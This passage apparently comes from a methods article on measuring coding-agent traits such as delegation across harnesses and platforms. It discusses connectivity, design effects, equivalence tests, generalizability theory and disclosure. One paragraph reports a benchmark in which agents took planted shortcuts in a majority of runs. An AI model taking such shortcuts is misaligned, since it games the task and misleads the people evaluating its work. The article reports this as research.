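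The equation also has no term for reasoning effort, which can change behaviour a great deal. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared effort levels for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The agent reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest level and 66.8% at the highest level tested. If two sources used different effort levels, an evaluator who pooled their runs could mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in how diligent the agents are.

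#### Reliability of the labels

The planful and deliberate factors depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which Zhao and colleagues compared with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The person labelled 11 steps as planning, and the model labelled 22. The person labelled 13 steps as using memory, and the model labelled none.

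A check this small gives only a rough figure, but the disagreement is large enough to cast doubt on what the factors mean. High split-half reliability doesn't remove that doubt, because a labeller that consistently labels routine announcements as plans will still produce stable scores.

Missing text could also distort the labels. Fifteen of the 18 OpenAI models have below-average planfulness, and some platforms receive only a summary of an OpenAI model's reasoning, which leaves fewer plans for the labeller to find. Correcting for the harness wouldn't fix this if a model's reasoning is hidden on every harness. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, because OpenAI's open-weight models also score low, and anyone running them can read their reasoning.

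Tool calls are easier to classify than plans. Badertdinov and Golubev classified them with fixed rules and ignored the reasoning text. When at least five of six language models agreed on the type of action, the rules gave the same type 82.4% of the time.

#### Why delegation is missing

The researchers excluded 2,162 multi-agent runs, so none of the six factors could reflect a tendency to delegate. Restoring those runs would not be enough to measure it. The labels come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which puts exchanges with other agents in the same top-level group as exchanges with users and tools. The features in A-B-D use only the top-level groups, so starting a sub-agent would look much like asking the user a question. An evaluator interested in delegation would have to add a label for it and count the runs in which it was possible.

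### Connectivity

Correcting for platforms requires models that ran on more than one platform. In the hypothetical table below, model A ran only on platform 1 and model B only on platform 2.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | not run |
| Model B | not run | 30% |
| Model C | 60% | 45% |

Without model C, we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap between A and B comes from the models and how much from the platforms. Software would still fit the mixed-effects equation to A's and B's runs alone, but it would attribute all 40 points to the platforms, because the equation pulls model effects towards zero and leaves platform effects unrestricted.

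Model C ran on both platforms and delegated 15 percentage points more often on platform 1. Applying the same increase to B gives an expected rate of 45% there, which makes the adjusted gap between A and B 25 points. This holds only if the platform changes B's rate by the same amount as C's. If B would actually delegate in 75% of runs on platform 1, it would delegate more often than A there, and the correction would rank the two models in the wrong order.

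The size of the correction is uncertain as well. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the adjusted gap of 25 points has a 95% interval of about 6 to 44 points. More runs of A and B would help only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from C. Running C more often, or running another model on both platforms, would help more.

The mixed-effects equation wouldn't give exactly 15 points for the platforms, because it also uses the raw comparison between A and B. This relies on the assumption that people choose a platform for a model without regard to the model's traits. If the standard deviation between models is 15 points, the estimated platform effect would be about 17 points with 100 runs per cell, leaving an adjusted gap of about 23 points. With ten runs per cell, the estimated effect would be about 24 points and the adjusted gap about 16. When there are few runs and developers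 pair models with platforms deliberately, the equation can remove part of a real difference between models.

Some published comparisons have no shared model or harness to connect the agents. Rombaut cites a study that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness with DeepSeek-V3 in the Prometheus harness. Zhao and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by dropping harnesses that ran only one model. But two models could still share one harness and two others another, with nothing to link the pairs. Their "connectivity" filter requires each model to have done two kinds of task, but not to have run on two harnesses. Their data are probably well connected anyway, because 17 or more models ran on a single harness in several of the benchmarks.

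#### Additive effects

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the effects of a harness's components roughly add up. It describes each combination of model and harness by how probable that combination makes the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. Adding the shifts from individual components approximately gave their combined shift, with an accuracy that varied between components and environments. However, correcting for platforms also requires each component to affect every model in the same way.

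An average effect of zero can also hide real changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the benchmark CORE-Bench in each of two harnesses, but with different outcomes on 12 of 39 tasks. It concludes that model and harness effects are "not cleanly separable". Some of the 12 differences could be due to chance, but either way, an additive correction based on these scores would be zero and would leave them all in place.

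#### Linking runs and shared subsets

If each agent ran only on its own platform, an evaluator can later rerun some of them on a shared one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Each agent ran in its native harness, so the researchers reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the harness does not explain the differences between models.

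That conclusion is too strong. The gap between the two models shrank from 20 points to 9 in the shared harness, but with 112 and 97 matched comparisons, a rough 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from −4 to 22. The evaluator would therefore need more linking runs to tell whether the models differ at all in OpenCode.

When most of the collected runs already share a harness, the evaluator can analyse only those. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 111 agents on Python tasks, and 107 of them used the same harness. They profiled each agent with eight measures of its working style, such as how often it tested its changes, and did this separately for two sets of code repositories. Matching profiles between the two sets identified the right agent 85.5% of the time, against about 1% by chance. Differences in the harness can't explain this, but some of the agents differed in reasoning effort, and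 they hadn't all done the same mix of tasks.

The same study shows how much a restricted comparison leaves out. In the shared harness, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing tool, compared with 92.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 changed less, making 69.0% of its edits through Python scripts in the shared harness and 54.6% in Codex.

### How connectivity changes the answer

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each scored on 500 tasks, to measure how much the estimated effect of the harness depends on connectivity. Bulut's equation resembles the one in A-B-D, but its outcome is the log-odds of solving a task, and it adds a term for each pairing of model and harness.

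Of the 111 models, 93 had run in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses had run only one model. Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness appeared with only one model, and repeated this until there were no more to remove. This left a connected core of 35 runs, with ten models and ten harnesses. The table shows how the variance in the agents' ability divides, with 95% intervals for the core in brackets.

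| | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Connected core | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |

Bulut presents the fall in the harness's share from 38% to 14% as a reason to distrust the first figure. In the full data, most runs use a model and a harness that appear in no other run, so the split between the two depends largely on the equation's assumptions.

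That is a good reason for distrust, but most of the fall in the harness share comes from a rise in the variance attributed to models, from 1.66 to 5.11. The variance attributed to harnesses fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the harness share in the core would have been 30%. The models in the core seem to differ more from one another, which lowers the harness share even if harnesses matter about as much as before. The interval for the harness share also includes 38%, so the two shares may not differ at all.

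Leaving out the pairing term raised the harness's share in the core from 14% to 19%. A-B-D has no pairing term, so some of what it subtracts as a harness effect may come from particular pairings.

Bulut repeated the analysis on 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 29 of 55 models had run in more than one harness. The harness's share was 8% on all runs and 5% in the core, so the choice between them made little difference in this better-connected set of runs.

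Those data also allowed the kind of test that A-B-D lacks. Bulut estimated each model's effect without using runs from a reference harness, Terminus 2, then compared it with the model's results in that harness. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both, so the ranking of models by ability carried over well. It is unknown whether planfulness would carry over as well, because success is a different kind of measure and a harness can change a model's working style without changing its scores.

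Bulut also predicted the scores of runs whose model and harness had both appeared in the data, but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, these predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Using the mean of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave an average error of 7.2 points, so the harness estimates did not improve the predictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they reduced the average error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

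Two of the study's files were broken. One marked every task as unsolved, though its reported score was 69.6%, and the other marked 89.8% as unsolved, though its reported score was 52.8%. Including them would have raised the pairing variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Anyone who reuses published runs should check the files against the reported totals before interpreting an interaction.

### What no correction repairs

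Correcting for platforms can badly distort results that contain structural zeros. Suppose platform 3 has no sub-agents. Model C delegates in 60% of its runs on platform 1 and in none on platform 3, so the estimated effect of platform 3 is −60 points. Model D ran only on platform 3 and also has a rate of zero. The correction adds 60 points to D's rate, giving an estimate of 60% that comes entirely from C's runs. Before correcting, the evaluator has to remove runs on platforms that lack the capability and treat D's tendency to delegate as unknown.

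A harness can also make a behaviour inevitable. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, where the model chooses its actions, and in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. The agent searched or read files at least twice before its first edit in 36% of SWE-agent runs and in all Agentless runs. Subtracting the difference from the Agentless runs would only reproduce the SWE-agent average. Agentless forces the model to explore the code, so those runs don't show whether it is inclined to explore when it has a choice.

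A different error arises when a platform gives an instruction to only one model, as Claude Code does with its delegation instruction for Claude Opus 5. Suppose Claude Code raises other models' delegation rates by 15 points, while this instruction lowers Opus 5's by 40. The correction would subtract 15 points from every model's rate, including Opus 5's, and attribute the instruction's effect to Opus 5 itself. Opus 5 would then look even more reluctant to delegate than before the correction. Only runs of Opus 5 without the instruction could reveal the mistake.

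#### Users who choose their platforms

Every agent can at least receive the same tasks on a benchmark, but in ordinary use people choose which jobs to bring to which product, so the same model may have done different work on each platform. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyses logs from 8,058 real sessions in Claude Code and Codex, with 743,819 tool calls. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. The difference could arise because users brought different jobs to the two products or because the products divide the same job into different numbers of calls, and the logs can't separate these explanations.

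Of the 7,244 sessions with at least one tool call, 563 (7.8%) started a sub-agent. That figure pools the two products and all their models, so it can't show which of them delegates more. Suppose both products delegated in 5% of small jobs and 25% of large ones. If large jobs made up 20% of the work on one product and 50% on the other, their overall rates would be 9% and 15%. An evaluator could remove this gap by comparing jobs of the same size, but only with a measure of size that doesn't depend on what the agent did.

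Such a measure went wrong twice in the log study. In a first analysis, sessions with more tool calls were more likely to delegate, with a slope of +0.65. But sub-agents' calls count towards the session's total, so delegating makes a session look larger. When the count included only calls up to the first delegation, the slope changed to −0.37. This was also an artefact, because a session that delegated in its third round now had few calls counted, however large the job was.

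A third analysis examined each round using only what had happened before it. The odds of a first delegation at that round were almost unrelated to how much tool output the agent had accumulated. Doubling the output multiplied the odds by 0.969. The number of rounds that had passed mattered much more. Doubling it cut the odds by about a third, and agents in these logs mostly delegated early or not at all.

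Even that result needs care, as He acknowledges. Sessions that have run for a long time without delegating are more likely to be ones that never would have delegated, perhaps because the job didn't suit it or the user had forbidden it. The odds of delegating would then fall over time even if no agent's willingness changed. Comparing two products this way has the same weakness, since a user who wants parallel work may choose the product known for it and then ask for sub-agents.

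The evaluator can match sessions on things fixed before the agent starts, such as the wording of the request and the size of the repository. Matching can't account for anything the logs don't record, including why a user chose the product. A company with access to both products could address this by asking some of its staff to assign each job to one of them at random.

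## Set the number of tasks and runs, and report the platform

Assigning jobs to products at random removes one source of bias, but with too few tasks, chance can still produce a large difference. The number of runs is a poor guide to the amount of evidence, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. An agent that delegates the audit of a large code repository once will probably do so again, so running that task a second time adds less information than running a new one.

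### What repeated runs are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. Here it is the share of the variance between runs that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0, two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of two different tasks, and at ρ = 1 every repeat gives the same result. If an evaluator runs each task m times, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

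design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each, and ρ is 0.32. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.28, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 44 independent runs. If the agent delegates in half of the 100 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The correct standard error is √2.28 times as large, or about 7.5 points, which widens the 95% interval from 40–60% to about 35–65%.

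The 0.32 is only an illustration. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question of the research benchmark GAIA. The ρ for correct answers ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. At 0.774, the 100 runs would give only as much information as 24 independent runs. The ρ for delegation may be quite different, so evaluators have to estimate it from repeated runs of their own tasks.

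Repeating tasks can't make up for having too few of them, because the repeats of one task never provide more information than 1/ρ independent runs. With ρ = 0.32, that limit is about three independent runs per task, or about 63 for 20 tasks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which language models rated each item ten times and the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

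The table shows four ways to spend 100 runs when ρ is 0.32 and the rate is 50%.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Worth in independent runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 44 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 76 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |

Mustahsan and colleagues also advise using as many tasks as possible before adding repeats. But they recommend a standard error that treats all runs as independent, which would give 5.0 in every row.

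Some repeats are still necessary, because an evaluator who runs each task once can't estimate ρ or see how consistent the agent is. Two runs of each task are enough for both and reduce precision only slightly.

More repeats make sense when the claim is about particular tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran 432 configurations of a coding agent five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. A single run therefore had a reliability of 0.461, and averaging five runs raises this to 0.81 by the Spearman–Brown formula. This supports using five runs to compare configurations on one of those tasks, but the extra runs don't help predict results on other tasks.

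### Pairing models on the same tasks

If models A and B each get their own 20 tasks, with five runs of each, the standard error of the gap between them is 10.7 points. Giving both models the same 20 tasks lowers the standard error without adding runs, because a task suited to delegation tends to raise both models' rates, so its effect on the gap partly cancels out. If the models' task-by-task tendencies correlate at 0.75, the standard error falls to 7.3 points. If they correlate perfectly, only run-to-run variation remains, and the standard error falls to 5.8 points.

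Gringras calculates the interval for the ReAct harness's effect on safety scores in two ways. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives −1.7 to +0.2 points. Matching answers to the same question gives −1.2 to −0.2 points, which is about half as wide and excludes zero.

Pairing also makes extra tasks less useful, because it already removes much of the variation between tasks. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, spreading the same runs over 100 tasks lowers the standard error of the gap only from 7.3 to 6.2 points. Extra tasks still help because the gap between the two models varies from task to task.

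Before running anything, an evaluator can work out the smallest true gap that the design would detect 80% of the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the formula for n tasks:

smallest detectable gap = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task-level gaps, and the two t values come from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. They add up to 2.95 for 20 tasks and 2.83 for 100. The design with 20 tasks would therefore detect a gap of about 22 points, and the one with 100 tasks about 17.

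Many published comparisons are too small to reliably detect the differences they report. Liu and Han calculate that running 45 programming tasks once in each of two harnesses would detect a 13-point difference in success rate only about half the time. The outcomes differed between the two runs on only about six tasks, and a paired test uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ. With 445 tasks, the detectable difference was about 5 points.

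### Resampling whole tasks

A bootstrap that resamples tasks rather than runs gives an interval without a separate estimate of ρ. For 20 tasks, the evaluator draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of every model's runs on each drawn task. The evaluator then calculates the gap between the models, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps as the ends of a 95% interval.

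Starace did this with 5,000 draws, keeping all attempts at a question together and using the same draws for every harness. Drawing attempts individually would have treated three attempts at one question as three separate questions. With only 20 tasks, the method tends to give slightly narrow intervals.

An evaluator can also compute an interval by holding the tasks fixed and resampling only the runs within them. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on 26 physics-engineering tasks with three runs of each, reports both kinds of interval. With the tasks fixed, the overall score has a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326, which describes how much the score would vary if the same agent repeated the same 26 tasks. To estimate how the agent would do on other engineering problems, the evaluator needs the interval that comes from resampling tasks.

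Neither kind of interval accounts for how results vary between platforms. Two or three platforms are too few to resample, so an evaluator with only that many should report the result for each.

### Showing that a platform makes no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was small. To claim that a platform makes no difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can reject differences larger than the margin in either direction, with a 5% risk of error.

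Liu and Han could claim that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent had equivalent success rates when averaged over four models. The rates differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to +1.2, which is within a 2-point margin. For single models, the intervals for eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The other four intervals extended beyond 5 points, so those comparisons did not establish equivalence.

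A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. Gringras used a margin of 2 points and found that the 0.8-point losses under ReAct and under the harness with a critic were statistically significant but within that margin. However, the average for the critic harness combined a 7.6-point loss on the bias benchmark with a 4.1-point gain on the benchmark about common misconceptions. Only four of the twelve combinations of harness and benchmark passed the equivalence test. An evaluator should therefore test each trait and each model separately before calling a platform neutral.

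Showing that two platforms are equivalent takes many runs. If both have a true delegation rate of 50%, an evaluator would need about 1,700 independent runs on each to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other. Pairing lowers that number, but a pilot of 50 runs can't support a claim of equivalence.

### Why interactions need more data

An interaction between model and platform is harder to detect than an average difference between the models. With two models and two platforms, the average difference is the mean of the models' gaps on the two platforms, while the interaction is one gap minus the other. If each of the four rates has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error is also 5 points for the average difference but 10 points for the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the average difference therefore takes four times as many runs,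 and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

In the earlier two-by-two example, A's lead changed by 50 points between platforms. Running each pairing 100 times independently would easily reveal a change that large, but would detect a 15-point change only about a third of the time.

Starace ran into this problem when testing the prediction that planning first helps more on tasks with attached documents, which is an interaction between harness and task. Only 16 questions had attached documents. Of ten tests, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result disappeared after Starace removed attempts affected by the technical fault.

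The extra runs can still be worthwhile. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, extra time raised the largest model's scores and lowered those of the two smaller models, so an average over all three would not have described any of them well.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and ratings, combines these sources of error in one calculation. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), researchers use it to find out how far a score from one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions they consider equally acceptable. For a trait, those conditions are tasks and platforms.

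The evaluator first estimates how much of the variance comes from each source, then predicts how reliable a larger or differently shaped experiment would be. If t tasks and p platforms are both samples from larger sets, and every model runs once on each combination, the coefficient for ranking models is

G = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MP)/p + σ²(E)/(tp)]

Here σ²(M) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and platforms, σ²(MT) is the model-task interaction, σ²(MP) is the model-platform interaction, and σ²(E) is everything else, including run-to-run variation. G is close to 1 if a new sample of tasks and platforms would rank the models in nearly the same way, and 0 if the ranking depends only on the sample. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups.

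The formula omits tasks and platforms that raise every model's rate equally, because they don't change the ranking. They do affect claims about the rate itself, such as "A delegates in 60% of runs".

Suppose the four variances for delegation are 100, 200, 100 and 1,600 squared points, in the order above. With 50 tasks and two platforms, G is 100 / (100 + 4 + 50 + 16) = 0.59. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises G only to 0.66, because the platform term in the denominator stays at 50. Using six platforms with the original 50 tasks raises G to 0.79 and takes 300 runs per model, compared with 1,000 for 500 tasks on two platforms.

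*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real success scores from nine agent benchmarks. The coefficient for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10, and on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same data gave coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairings of model and harness, because the harness's contribution then counts as part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A leaderboard that ranks products very reliably can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

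The values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the models. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, but its 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

#### What a composite score can bear

Gringras calculated the coefficient for a single safety score that averages four benchmarks, using five models in four configurations. Benchmarks take the place of tasks in the formula. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

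Taken at face value, a coefficient of 0.251 means that models' composite scores correlate at only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.251) with the averages they would get over all similar benchmarks and configurations. The main reason is that the models rank differently on different benchmarks, which accounts for about 59% of the estimated variance. Doubling the configurations to eight and tripling the benchmarks to twelve would raise the coefficient from 0.251 to a projected 0.51.

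The interval matters more than the estimate because it includes both a useless score and a very good one. The interval comes from resampling only five models, so adding questions to each benchmark would do little to narrow it. The estimate also changes to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

The composite can describe how those models did on those benchmarks in those configurations, but it can't justify claiming that one model is generally safer than another or releasing a model because it passes a threshold. The study also doesn't prove that composites are worthless. Anyone who wants to combine delegation, planning and persistence into one "autonomy" score should calculate the same coefficient first, and report the separate rates if it is low or very uncertain.

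### A disclosure list for traits

Readers need to know the platform to judge how far a result generalizes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card", a structured description with minimum fields for seven layers of the harness. The card is designed for success scores, so the right-hand column adds what a reader needs to interpret a delegation rate.

| Layer | The card's fields include | Add for delegation |
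|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, limits on time and steps | Whether sub-agents' steps count towards the limits |
| Tools | Tool list, format, error messages | The number of runs in which the sub-agent tool worked |
| Context | Size limit, compression, retrieval, memory | The full standing instructions, marking any that only some models receive |
| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation policy | Who can start a sub-agent, how many and how deep |
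| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints | Where sub-agents' logs are, and whether the analysis includes them |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | Which checks the platform starts by itself |
| Governance | Permissions, approval by people | How many attempts to delegate the platform refused |

The largest gap is in the third row, because the card's minimum fields don't include the text of the system prompt. Without that text, nobody could discover that one model had an instruction against delegating.

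Whether a step limit includes sub-agents' calls can also affect a comparison. In Liu and Han's experiment, the limit applied only to the main conversation and didn't count those calls. A model that delegates can then do more work than one that doesn't, so it may look more persistent.

The verification row is essential for a study of how often agents check their work. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the strongest prompt to verify raised the share of runs that checked answers against reference data from 19% to only 22%. The share roughly tripled when agents were given a tool that scored their answers, though calls to the tool itself account for some of that increase.

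The card describes the platform, so a report on a trait also needs a description of the data and the claim:

- The number of opportunities and the choice rate for each model, with the rule that defines an opportunity.
- The number of tasks, the runs of each, ρ, and how the evaluator calculated the intervals.
- Every exclusion, with its reason, its count for each model and platform, and the main result with and without it.
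- The platforms tested, with versions and dates, how the evaluator chose them, and which other platforms the claim is meant to cover.

Justified exclusions can still change the result. Gringras removed 2,696 of 62,808 records, 2,000 of them because the provider had answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. Keeping those 2,000 would have attributed one model's behaviour to another. But the coefficient was 0.00 before exclusions and 0.251 afterwards, so readers need both figures.

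### Rewriting an overbroad claim

The claim "Model A delegates more than model B" doesn't specify a platform, task or rate. Each design supports a narrower claim, illustrated here with invented results.

| Design | A sentence it could support |
|---|---|
| One shared platform | "On platform 1, with the same instructions and 100 tasks, A delegated in 60% of runs and B in 45%, a gap of 15 points (95% interval 3 to 27)." |
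| Native products | "At default settings in November 2026, A's product delegated in 60% of runs and B's product in 40%." |
| Delegation required | "When told to delegate, both models did so in every run, so B's lower rate elsewhere is not an inability to delegate." |
| Crossed design | "A delegated more often than B on two of the three platforms and less often on the third." |
| Correction of published runs | "Where both models could delegate, A's adjusted rate was 12 points higher, assuming that each platform changes both models' rates equally." |
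| Platforms sampled from a list | "Averaged over ten platforms drawn at random from a list of 40, A delegated 9 points more often than B (95% interval 2 to 16)." |

Only the last sentence makes a claim about untested platforms, and that claim covers only those on the list. The interval for that claim has to come from resampling platforms as well as tasks. With the crossed design, the evaluator should also report the gap and interval for each platform, since an apparent reversal on the third platform could be chance.

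If the interval for a gap includes zero, the experiment didn't establish which model delegates more. Concluding that A and B delegate equally often requires an interval that lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance.
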